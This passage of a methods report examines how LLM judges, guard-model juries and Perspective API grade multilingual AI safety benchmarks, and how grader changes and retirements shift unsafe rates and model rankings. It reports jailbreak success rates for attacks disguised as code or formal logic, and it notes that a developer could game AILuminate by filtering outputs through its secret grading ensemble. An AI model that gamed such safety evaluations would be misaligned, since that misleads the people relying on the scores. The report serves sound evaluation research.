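| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni, PAIR | Partial compliance counted | 14 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Haiku | Rules to LLM judge | 16 | −28 |

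Two models seven points apart can swap places even when only the judge's prompt changes. When the gap is above ten points, the order has mostly held between LLM judges that use the same definition of harm. If the new grader works differently or counts different responses as unsafe, even a 15-point gap may not preserve the order. These thresholds come from a handful of cases, mostly in English, so a study in other languages should allow a wider margin.

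When many models have similar scores, the data cannot support an exact ranking. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models in English and three other languages, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Scores run from 0 to 1, and safer models score higher. Across all four languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89, Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 and Mistral Large scored 0.17. A similar judge would probably leave those three in the same order. Nine other models scored between 0.48 and 0.64, with gaps of at most 0.04 between adjacent scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, so a stricter judge could put either one first by changing a few labels.

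Grouping models with close scores into tiers avoids false precision, but it can hide large gaps. If adjacent models within 0.05 of each other share a tier, all nine models in the middle end up together, even though Llama 3.3 70B (0.64) is well ahead of DeepSeek R1 (0.48). A list of the pairs that keep their order under every grader avoids this problem and still shows which models the data can't separate.

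## When several graders are better than one

Combining graders helps when each one is fairly accurate in every language and they make different mistakes. If most of the graders are inaccurate in a language, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single grader. The vote can also reverse a ranking that each grader would get right alone.

### What each rule does to errors

A majority vote labels a response unsafe when more than half of the graders do. An "any" rule needs only one unsafe label, while an "all" rule needs every grader to label the response unsafe. Researchers can also average the graders' scores or unsafe rates, or give more weight to graders that match human labels. They can also accept the labels on which every grader agrees and send the remaining responses to people.

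Suppose three graders each detect a share s of unsafe responses, and their errors are independent, so one grader's miss says nothing about whether the others will miss the same response. A majority vote catches an unsafe response if all three flag it (probability s³) or exactly two do (probability 3s²(1 − s)). Its detection rate is

S = s³ + 3s²(1 − s) = 3s² − 2s³.

Replacing s with f gives the vote's false-alarm rate. The table assumes that each grader detects 80% of unsafe responses in language A and 40% in language B, and flags 5% of safe responses in both. The last row assumes that people always label correctly.

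| Rule | Unsafe caught in A | Unsafe caught in B | Gap in points | Safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, or the average of three rates | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 | 5.0% |
| Majority vote | 89.6% | 35.2% | 54.4 | 0.7% |
| Unsafe if any grader says so | 99.2% | 78.4% | 20.8 | 14.3% |
| Unsafe only if all say so | 51.2% | 6.4% | 44.8 | 0.01% |
| Disagreements go to people | 99.2% | 78.4% | 20.8 | 0.01% |

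The vote improves detection in A but reduces it in B, where each grader misses most of the harm and the majority is therefore usually wrong. If the graders' errors are independent, a vote raises any detection rate above 50% and lowers any rate below it. If each grader detects 95% of the harm in one language and 80% in the other, the vote detects 99.3% and 89.6%, which narrows the gap.

Widening the gap can change the ranking. If 10% of responses in A and 25% in B are truly unsafe, one of these graders gives 12.5% for A and 13.8% for B, which is the right order. The majority vote gives 9.6% for A and 9.3% for B, so B wrongly looks safer. The "any" rule gives 22.8% for A and 30.3% for B, which is the right order but overstates both rates, especially A's.

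The "any" rule has the opposite weakness, because it magnifies differences in false alarms. If three independent graders each had HaloGuard 2.0's false-alarm rates (4.7% in English and 12.8% in Hindi), the "any" rule would flag 13.4% of safe responses in English and 33.7% in Hindi, while a majority vote would flag 0.6% and 4.5%. A team therefore needs to know each grader's errors in each language to tell which rule is fairer.

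*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies the logic of the "any" rule to database code, accepting a query only when every judge accepts it. This makes sense when letting bad code through is worse than rejecting good code. A safety ranking instead needs errors to be spread evenly across languages and models.

Sending disagreements to people combines the high detection of the "any" rule with the low false-alarm rate of the "all" rule. But if 10% of responses are unsafe, the three graders disagree on about 18% of responses in A and 20% in B, so people would have to read nearly 19,000 of every 100,000 responses. They would still not see the 21.6% of unsafe responses in B that all three graders miss. They could estimate that missed harm by labelling a random sample of the responses that every grader marked safe.

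### Averages and weights

Averaging the graders' unsafe rates also averages their errors, so it doesn't widen the gap the way a vote can. But one very strict grader can dominate the average, and XSafety chose not to average its judges after finding two of them far too strict.

Averaging several graders' scores for each response requires a common scale. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, FlowJudge scored responses from 1 to 5 and Glider scored them from 0 to 4, so a 4 was the top score from Glider but not from FlowJudge. A third grader, based on GPT-5-nano, returned only true or false.

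An average also keeps any bias that the graders share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave medical answers for quality and safety. The three graders agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The team used 300 expert scores to calibrate the average.

Weights learned from human labels are most useful when one grader is much better than the others. Suppose one grader detects 90% of unsafe responses in a language and two others detect 40%. A majority vote would catch only 59.2%, because the two weaker graders often outvote the good one. A weighted rule can prevent this by giving the good grader's judgment more weight than the other two combined.

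The weights should come from labels in the language being graded, since the best grader in English may be the worst in Swahili. But a sample often contains so few unsafe responses that two or three of them could determine which grader gets the most weight.

### Shared blind spots

Real graders rarely make independent errors. Developers often build guard models from the same few base models and train them on overlapping data. If several guard models learned to detect harm in Swahili from machine-translated English examples, they might all miss the same slang.

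Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of voting even in a language that the graders read well. In language A, suppose all three graders miss the same one in ten unsafe responses, and each independently detects 88.9% of the rest. Each grader still detects 80% overall, but the vote catches 86.9% instead of 89.6%. Adding more graders with the same blind spot could not raise detection above 90% under any voting rule. If the graders made exactly the same mistakes, the vote would catch 80%, the same as one grader.

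In language B, shared errors can make the vote less harmful. If all the graders miss the same half of the unsafe responses, and each independently detects 80% of the rest, the vote catches 44.8% of all unsafe responses, slightly more than the 40% that one grader catches. Assuming that all errors are independent therefore overstates both the benefit in A and the damage in B.

The seven guards in the Chinese comparison likely share a blind spot for acrostics, so a vote among them would probably miss most of the unsafe ones too.

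### The case for juries

The usual argument for a jury, or panel of LLM judges, is that models from different developers have different biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) against GPT-4 on question answering and general chat, not safety.

On three question-answering datasets, the panel of graders chose each label by majority vote. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. For chat, the panel ranked models by the average of its judges' scores. This ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the one from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of responses, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's ranking. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

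The panel's advantage over its own members was much smaller. The best member had kappas of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87 on the three datasets, and was slightly ahead of the panel on the last. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73.

The panel reduced bias between models. On a harder set of questions, Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's accuracy scores for different models were from the human scores. The standard deviation of these errors was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. For a ranking, this reduction in bias matters more than a small gain in overall agreement.

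Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested juries on their earlier task of choosing the safer of two responses. One jury contained the larger model from each of five families, and another contained the smaller ones. A third had only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. Each jury decided by majority vote.

The juries agreed with people on 70% or 71% of comparisons, while single judges ranged from 62% to 71%. Using a jury therefore avoided the risk of choosing a poor judge, but juries agreed with people no more often than the best single judge did. On sexually explicit material, Mistral Large agreed with people 73% of the time, but the jury of large models, which included it, agreed only 63% of the time.

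The jury with opposing biases was the least affected by superficial features of the responses. Llama tended to favour the response shown first and Claude the one shown second, so these preferences partly cancelled out. But both favoured responses that opened with an apology, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral, so the vote reduced that bias without removing it.

### Six judges in six languages

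*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on multilingual juries. The study tested six judges on the same responses in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

The requests fell into two groups. The "misuse" group had 300 requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields, such as setting a credit limit from someone's financial details. The "violence" group had 56 requests about more obvious harms, including violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o mini answered every request in English, and Google Translate produced the other five versions of each request and response.

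Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave enough warnings. The first table shows how consistently each judge answered the safety question across the six languages. It gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, followed by the percentage of matching labels.

| Judge | Misuse | Violence |
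|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) |
| GPT-4o mini | – (100%) | 0.50 (85%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) |
| Command A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) |

GPT-4o mini has no alpha for misuse because it gave every response the same label, evidently "safe". Its labels were perfectly consistent but useless for telling safe from unsafe responses. It was also grading its own answers.

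The second table shows how well the six judges agreed with one another on safety within each language.

| Language | Misuse | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| French | −0.02 (77%) | 0.61 (90%) |
| Arabic | −0.01 (79%) | 0.60 (91%) |
| Farsi | −0.02 (77%) | 0.56 (91%) |
| Hindi | −0.03 (75%) | 0.48 (90%) |
| Telugu | −0.04 (78%) | 0.42 (90%) |

For misuse, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict in any language, including English. The French and Farsi misuse results are identical to two decimal places on all six questions, probably because of a copying error.

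For violence, alpha was lower in Hindi and Telugu than in English, although the percentage of matching labels hardly changed. With only 56 responses per language, a few labels could account for much of the difference. The judges agreed much more on whether a response was a refusal, with an alpha of 0.89 to 0.93 in the violence group. On cultural sensitivity, alpha was close to zero.

Most of the disagreement on misuse came from Claude Haiku, which labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The published averages imply that the other five judges matched on about 93% of labels. A majority vote would therefore label nearly every response safe, while the "any" rule would label most of them unsafe. If people reviewed every disagreement, they would have to read at least 55% of the responses.

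It isn't clear that the majority was right. The judges' prompt included advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage, in its examples of unsafe content. In one case, Gemini labelled a bare credit-score prediction safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi label. The study has no human labels for the full set, so it can't show which judge was most accurate.

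Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judges don't share a definition of safety, and doubt that combining them is valid in multilingual work. They suggest choosing judges for a jury partly by how well they agree with one another. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did partly the opposite and chose judges whose biases differed. A good jury needs members that apply the same definition of harm but make different mistakes. Agreement alone isn't enough to identify such a jury, because judges also agree when they make the same mistakes.

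The study doesn't show whether a jury would rank languages correctly. It doesn't report each judge's unsafe rate by language, and the responses were translations of the same English text. That design isolates changes in the judges, but it leaves out the mistakes and phrasing that models produce when they answer directly in Hindi or Telugu.

### One judge voting across translations

A team can also translate one response into several languages, have the same judge grade each version and take a majority vote. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B as both judge and translator. The model judged whether answers to reasoning, reading and knowledge questions were correct, so the test did not cover safety.

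| Dataset | Judge alone | Vote across languages |
|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 58.6% | 49.0% |
| Wino-X | 67.0% | 50.4% |
| Wino-X-Mt | 49.0% | 50.2% |
| XStoryCloze | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Belebele | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| MMLU-ProX | 56.2% | 57.1% |

Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Voting reduced accuracy to roughly that level on XCOPA and Wino-X, and raised it by only about one point on the other datasets. Poor translations may explain some of the drop, since a small model that misreads a language is also likely to translate it badly.

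The disagreements were still useful. When Fu and Lu gave the judge its conflicting labels and explanations from different languages and asked it to grade again, for up to three rounds, accuracy rose to 63.4% on XCOPA and 72.9% on Wino-X. This supports reviewing disagreements rather than settling them by a vote, although a review by the same model is not a human check.

### MLCommons' ensemble

The best-known safety benchmark that uses a jury is AILuminate, from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons. *AILuminate* (2025) describes guard models and prompted general-purpose models that together label each response. The team considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, AegisGuard, ShieldGemma, and models from the Llama, Mistral and Aya families. It fine-tuned some of its evaluators on responses labelled by three people.

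MLCommons keeps secret which graders are in its final ensemble and how it combines their results. Otherwise, a developer could put the same ensemble in front of its model as a filter and get a perfect score even if the resulting system weren't perfectly safe. The secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether one grader drives a result or whether the graders disagree more in French than in English.

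The team chose its rule mainly to minimise missed harm and give repeatable results, and accepted many false alarms in return. It argues that the false alarms largely cancel out because the same ensemble scores both the system being graded and the reference system it is compared with. A "Good" grade means an unsafe rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, and "Poor" means at least three times the reference rate.

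False alarms do not cancel in a ratio, however. MLCommons reports that the evaluator in its later, English-only jailbreak benchmark misses 17.1% of unsafe responses and flags 29.7% of safe ones. This evaluator uses an improved subset of the original ensemble, according to *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose those error rates applied to an ordinary safety test in which 2% of the reference system's responses and 8% of another system's were truly unsafe. The second system has four times the rate of unsafe responses, so it should be graded "Poor". The evaluator would instead report 30.8% for the reference system and 34.0% for the other, a ratio of 1.1, and the grade would be "Good". The real false-alarm rate may be much lower on ordinary responses, many of which are plain refusals, but the example shows why using the same ensemble on both systems isn't enough.

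MLCommons publishes AILuminate results in English and French. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives French grades for systems such as Gemma 2 9B, but no error rates for the evaluator in French. Without those rates, a French grade is hard to compare with an English one, even when the same ensemble produced both.

### One combined score or a range

A single score is easier to use for decisions such as whether to buy or release a system, which is why AILuminate gives each system an overall grade. It also prevents a team from choosing whichever grader favours its model, if the team fixes the scoring rule before seeing the results. Combining several graders can reduce random errors when each is accurate in every language.

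Reporting each grader's results separately is better for judging a ranking. Separate results show whether a language or model changes place when the grader changes, and they don't hide differences between definitions of harm. In the misuse test, a combined unsafe rate could be close to zero or well above half, depending on the rule for combining the graders' verdicts, while separate rates would show that Claude Haiku was applying a stricter standard.

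Reporting only the range from a model's lowest to highest unsafe rate can hide the graders' agreement on which model is safer. Suppose one grader gives models X and Y rates of 5% and 8%, and another gives them 12% and 16%. The ranges, 5–12% for X and 8–16% for Y, overlap even though both graders rank X as safer. A table with one column per grader would show the shared ranking.

Graders may all make the same mistakes, so a narrow range between their results isn't a margin of error. For a multilingual comparison, the safest default is to publish each grader's rates by language beside the human-labelled results. If the team also needs one number for a decision, it can add a combined score, preferably using a rule it has checked against human labels in every language.

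## Recording the grader and coping with version changes

A developer can change a grader without changing its name. Two studies that name the same grader, such as Perspective API or GPT-4o, may have used different versions, and an update may account for part of the difference between their unsafe rates. Developers also shut down old versions, often within two or three years, and after that nobody can repeat the grading.

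### Old texts scored again

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect of such updates on English text. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The dataset's creators had scored the texts with Perspective API by September 2020 and counted scores above 0.5 as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

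The newer version looks more accurate where scores changed most. It lowered the score of a sentence that began by defining arthropods from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score of one about an Indonesian football club from 0.87 to 0.01. It also raised the scores of several sentences with obscenities run together into new words from below 0.25 to above 0.5. But even an update that only corrects mistakes makes old and new scores impossible to compare.

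HELM, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding models, shows how changes to a grader can affect a ranking. Each of its 37 models wrote five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and HELM kept the scores from when each model joined. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes of rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but fell three places because other models passed it. The least toxic models hardly moved, and recently added models kept their scores. HELM's original order therefore depended partly on when each model had joined.

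Papers that copy scores from earlier papers have the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making a language model less toxic, was published in late 2022 with a worst-case toxicity of 33.2% (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts). A few months later the same continuations scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the change. The UDDIA paper had copied the scores of competing methods from a 2021 paper. When all the methods were rescored at the same time, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than it had in the published comparison.

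Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Researchers often report toxicity separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, which they sort using the grader's scores. If they rescore the continuations but keep the old groups, the toxic group still contains thousands of prompts that the grader's new version scores as non-toxic, and the models look less toxic than they should. A multilingual study that uses a grader to select its prompts would have to rescore the prompts too.

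None of these results shows how an update affects the ranking of languages. Perspective has separate models for German and Portuguese, so an update could change the scores in only one language.

### The end of Perspective API

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Google retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so researchers could not request an old version or report which one they had used. Google announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

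Perspective API will close at the end of 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. Teams can score stored responses until then. From 2027, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old responses to check a published result, or to score a new model's responses for comparison with old ones.

To preserve some of this evidence, Hartmann and colleagues sent 77 public datasets and benchmarks to the API between May 22 and August 28, 2026, and released the scores. The scores cover 5.9 million texts, 95.7% of those submitted. Most failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record has six scores, the language, the time of the request and an identifier for finding the text in its original dataset.

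Anyone can use the release to measure how far older published scores had drifted by mid-2026, by comparing the two sets of scores for the same text. A team choosing a replacement can also run a new classifier on the same texts and check which cut-off best matches Perspective's labels in each language. The match may be worse on chatbot responses, since many of the datasets consist of online comments.

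The scores can't recover the versions used for grading in papers from 2021 or 2023, and they don't cover model responses outside the 77 datasets. Some texts may also be gone, because several datasets link to social media posts that users can delete. The release may also mix versions, since Google could have updated the model during those 14 weeks. Readers could detect an update from the request times only if the team had scored the same texts more than once.

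Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement. Five are technical:

- fixed, citable versions
- a stated definition of what the tool measures and where it stops applying
- the context of a text as input
- scores that reflect how far people agree
- separate validation for every language

The other five requirements concern governance: independence from any one company, open weights and annotation records, a definition made with the communities affected, continuous outside audits, and funding from several sources. The paper concludes that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements.

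Separate validation matters most for a ranking of languages. One study they cite found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Any single cut-off between those scores would make Hindi look safer.

### Judges with moving names and end dates

Developers offer many LLM judges under two kinds of name. A dated snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should always refer to the same model. A moving name refers to whichever model the developer currently prefers. According to Google's changelog, gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

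Google also redirects model names that appear to refer to a fixed version. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and since October 8 it has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. *EmbodiSafety* used Gemini 3.7 Flash as one of its judges. Anyone who reruns its code today would get that judge's labels from Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, possibly without noticing.

By contrast, a request for a retired Claude model returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. An error is less convenient than a redirect but much safer for research, because the team knows it has lost its grader.

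The next table gives the status of judges from studies described earlier. The dates come from Anthropic's and Google's pages, OpenAI's list of November 2026, and the older list in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The source for Gemini 2.5 Pro is Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Judge | Where it graded | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | XSafety, as an alternative judge | April 20, 2026, for the last of three sizes |
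| Gemini 3.7 Flash | *EmbodiSafety* | Redirected since October 8, 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSafety | October 23, 2026, for the last chat version |
| GPT-4 | MultiJail | October 23, 2026, for the last standard version |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | The 2026 study of 61 configurations | November 30, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same study | Redirected from December 1, 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yoon and colleagues' helpfulness test | December 11, 2026 |
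| GPT-4o | *MUSE* and others | January 14, 2027, for the last two snapshots |
| GPT-4.1 | Yoon and colleagues' unsafe rates | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | The 2026 study of 61 configurations | None announced by November 2026 |

The study of 61 configurations is less than a year old, but neither judge it used to check GPT-5.2 is still available under its own name. Google gave little warning. On September 18 it said it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice, but on November 2 it announced the redirect.

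Written notice periods are only a rough guide to how much warning a provider will give before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but its list of shutdowns shows only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A retired model may remain available elsewhere, because Amazon's and Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access after a shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements cause researchers to lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again, but gives no date.

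Hosted moderation services change in the same way. OpenAI ended its text-moderation models in October 2025 and recommended omni-moderation instead. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the model behind the name omni-moderation-latest may also change, which would repeat the problem they found with Perspective.

### Moving to a new judge

A team that kept its responses and the old judge's labels can still compare a new judge with the old one after the old one becomes unavailable. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, using English HarmBench requests that they had disguised as code or formal logic. GPT-5-nano graded the responses they collected in May. They later had GPT-5-mini regrade every stored response and published results from both judges.

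GPT-5-mini graded fewer attacks as successful than the old grader did. Across 60 combinations of model, attack and defence, the success rate changed by between −22 and +1 points, with an average fall of 6.8. It fell by 12.3 points for models with no defence, but by two points or less where a defence had already brought the rate close to zero. Regrading everything was the right choice because subtracting 6.8 points from every old rate would have given wrong results.

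Their main result was that attaching an unrelated image made attacks fail more often against ECSO, a defence that rechecks a model's answer only when the request includes an image. Both judges agreed on the direction of this effect for nine of the ten pairs of model and attack. The paper counts all ten, but in the tenth almost no attack succeeded with or without the image.

The order of models was less stable. The table gives the percentage of 100 formal-logic attacks that succeeded without an image, a condition in which ECSO has no effect.

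| Model | GPT-5-nano as judge | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 59 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 42 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite goes from third most vulnerable to least vulnerable, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.6. ECSO's effect changed less because it is a large difference within one model, so much of the judge's strictness cancels out. Strictness cancels out less in a ranking because it can affect each model differently. GPT-5-mini lowered one model's score by 20 points and another's by two.

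The table also shows the danger of mixing judges. GPT-4o mini is more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under both judges. But a team that kept the old judge's result for Flash-Lite (59%) and graded GPT-4o mini with the new judge (54%) would have reported the opposite order.

OpenAI's shutdown date for both judges is December 11, 2026, so any later work needs a third judge. The stored responses make that possible.

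### Guard models with fixed weights

A team that uses a downloadable guard model can avoid silent updates and shutdowns by keeping a copy of the weights. If it also publishes the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do, another team can check that it has the same file. A family name such as Llama Guard 3 doesn't identify the file, because the family has more than one size and people share compressed copies that can give different labels.

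The weights are only part of the grader. Users can change Llama Guard's harm list, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers track versions of these lists no more carefully than Google did with Perspective. The team should therefore save the harm list, the template that combines it with the request and response, and the code that turns the guard's output into a label.

Fixed weights also go out of date because people invent new slurs and coded phrases, which gives developers a good reason to retrain graders. A guard frozen in 2024 will miss terms that appeared in 2026, and it may fall behind faster in some languages than in others. For a benchmark that runs for years, it makes sense to grade every response with both the frozen guard, for comparisons over time, and a newer grader, for the current ranking.

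### What to report about a grader

The next table lists what readers need to know about any grader. The last column gives these details for an invented study, in which three models answer MultiJail's 315 prompts in English, Thai and Swahili, and an invented judge, Arbiter 2, grades the 2,835 responses.

| Item | Reason | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | One name can cover several models | Arbiter 2, snapshot of August 3, 2026, through its maker's own service |
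| Scoring dates | For a service without version numbers, the date is the only clue to the version | September 14 to 16, 2026, with the languages in random order |
| Full prompt or harm list | Small changes in wording can move rates by many points | English prompt with 14 harm types, published in full |
| Cut-off | It decides the borderline cases | Scores from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe); 1 to 3 count as unsafe |
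| Sampling settings | Randomness can change a label | The service offers no settings; one run per response |
| Translation and shortening | The grader may not have read the original text, or all of it | None; the judge read full responses in the original language |
| Supported languages | The maker may not have tested the others | English and Thai; the maker does not list Swahili |
| Invalid replies and failed gradings | Both can change the number of responses behind a rate | Invalid: 4 English, 11 Thai, 96 Swahili. Failed after two retries: 1, 2 and 9. The rates leave out both |
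| Agreement with people, by language | Uneven errors can reorder languages | Native speakers labelled 200 random valid responses per language. Harm caught: 92%, 88%, 70%. Safe responses flagged: 2%, 3%, 2% |
| Released responses and labels | Others need them for regrading | One row per response, with text, score, label and date |

Suppose Arbiter 2 reports unsafe rates of 11% in English, 20% in Thai and 17% in Swahili. Applying the earlier formula with the error rates in the table corrects these to 10%, 20% and 22%, which makes Swahili the most unsafe language. The order of Swahili and Thai is still uncertain, because the Swahili sample would contain only about 40 unsafe responses. The estimated share of unsafe responses the grader catches therefore has a standard deviation of about seven points, which alone puts the corrected Swahili rate between about 20% and 25%. A reader with only the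 reported rates would have no reason to doubt that Swahili was safer than Thai.

The order of grading matters because the grader's version could change partway through. If the team had graded English on Monday and Swahili on Wednesday, a version change on Tuesday would look like a difference between the languages. If they graded in random order, the change would affect all three languages about equally.

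A report needs to state how a cut-off was applied as well as its value, and publishing the code makes both clear. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM both use a Perspective score of 0.5 as the cut-off for toxicity, but Pozzobon and colleagues found that RealToxicityPrompts uses the score for the whole text, while HELM uses the score for the first section that Perspective picks out. The RealToxicityPrompts paper also gives the rule as 0.5 or above, but its code requires more than 0.5.

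A grader may shorten a text without warning, so this is easy to overlook. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A response that is polite for the first 501 characters and harmful afterwards could therefore pass. The limit would also affect languages differently, since 501 characters of Chinese usually convey much more than 501 characters of English.

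Temperature, the main sampling setting, controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Researchers often set it to zero to make a judge's labels more repeatable. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its service dated October 21, 2026. Researchers who used temperature zero with an older Claude model can't do so with a new one, so the report should say when a service doesn't let them set the temperature.

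Releasing only identifiers is enough if the texts are available elsewhere, as with the public datasets behind the Perspective scores. It is not enough for new model responses, because no other copy exists and the model may refuse or answer differently next time. If a team thinks some responses are too dangerous to publish, it can publish their labels and share the text with researchers on request.

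### A control set for catching changes

A control set is a fixed group of responses that a team grades again whenever the grader may have changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend one for benchmarks like HELM. The maintainers rescore the set each time they add a model, and if the scores have changed, they rescore every earlier model. If they can't rescore a model, they either mark its results as out of date or remove them from that version of the benchmark.

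A multilingual control set needs the same number of responses in every language, perhaps 300, and some from every model. Like any regrading test, it should have human labels. It should also include many harmful and borderline responses. When the grader changed from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, rates hardly changed where nearly every attack had already failed, so a control set made up mostly of refusals would have missed the difference.

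The team should grade the set twice at the start, since some judges' verdicts on the same responses change even without an update. Zhang, Guan and colleagues reran two attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and got exactly the same 100 responses each time, but the judge's verdict changed on seven responses to one attack and three to the other.

The rule for rescoring everything has to separate an update from this background noise. For each language, let a be the number of control responses that went from safe to unsafe and b the number that went from unsafe to safe. If the changes are random, a and b should be about equal, and their difference has a standard deviation of about √(a + b). A simple rule is to rescore everything if, in any language,

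|a − b| > 2√(a + b).

In this invented check, each language has 300 control responses.

| Language | Safe to unsafe (a) | Unsafe to safe (b) | Difference | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Thai | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Swahili | 18 | 4 | 14 | 9.4 |

Swahili is over the limit. Its unsafe rate on the control set has risen by 4.7 points although no response has changed, and a rise of that size is enough to reorder many of the rankings described earlier. The team should regrade all its stored responses in all three languages. If it regraded only the Swahili ones, it would be comparing languages graded by different versions of the grader.

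With ten languages, this rule would raise a false alarm in roughly one check in three. Using 3 instead of 2 in the formula cuts that to about 3%, but makes small changes easier to miss. Using 3 makes sense when regrading is expensive, and 2 when the ranking depends on small gaps. Many changes in both directions are also worth investigating, even if they cancel out, because the new version may be stricter for some models or harms and more lenient for others.

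A team using a hosted grader should run the check before grading each new batch, because the developer may not announce an update. Each check should compare the new labels with the original ones. If it compares them only with those from the previous check, a series of small updates could each stay under the limit and still add up to a large change.

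## Checking whether a published comparison can be reproduced

Someone who repeats a published comparison may get the same numbers, the same order or only the same conclusion. *Responsible Replicable Research* (Mieskes, 2025) uses this distinction from Cohen and colleagues (2018), who separate values, findings and conclusions. A value is one number, such as ChatGPT's unsafe rate of 28.25% in Bengali on MultiJail. A finding is a relationship between values, such as Bengali being less safe than English. A conclusion is a broad claim based on the results, for example that safety training carries over poorly to languages with little training text.

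| Target | What the reader needs | Why the attempt might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers | Stored responses, the same grader version, its prompt and cut-off, and the rules for invalid replies and failed gradings | Any of these changed, or the grader's labels vary by chance |
| Same order | Stored responses and at least one working grader | The order depends on the grader, or the gaps were too small |
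| Same conclusion | Prompts, models and a grader, all of which can be new | The prompts, models, responses or grader differ in a way that matters |

Getting the same numbers is weak evidence that they are right, because a grader with fixed weights repeats its mistakes. The ranking can also stay the same when every number changes, as often happens with a stricter judge. Even conclusions, which should be the easiest to reproduce, often fail to reproduce. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites a 2019 finding that teams did not reach the same conclusions in 24.9% of attempts to reproduce their own results and 56.7% of attempts to reproduce other teams' results.

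### What published benchmarks allow

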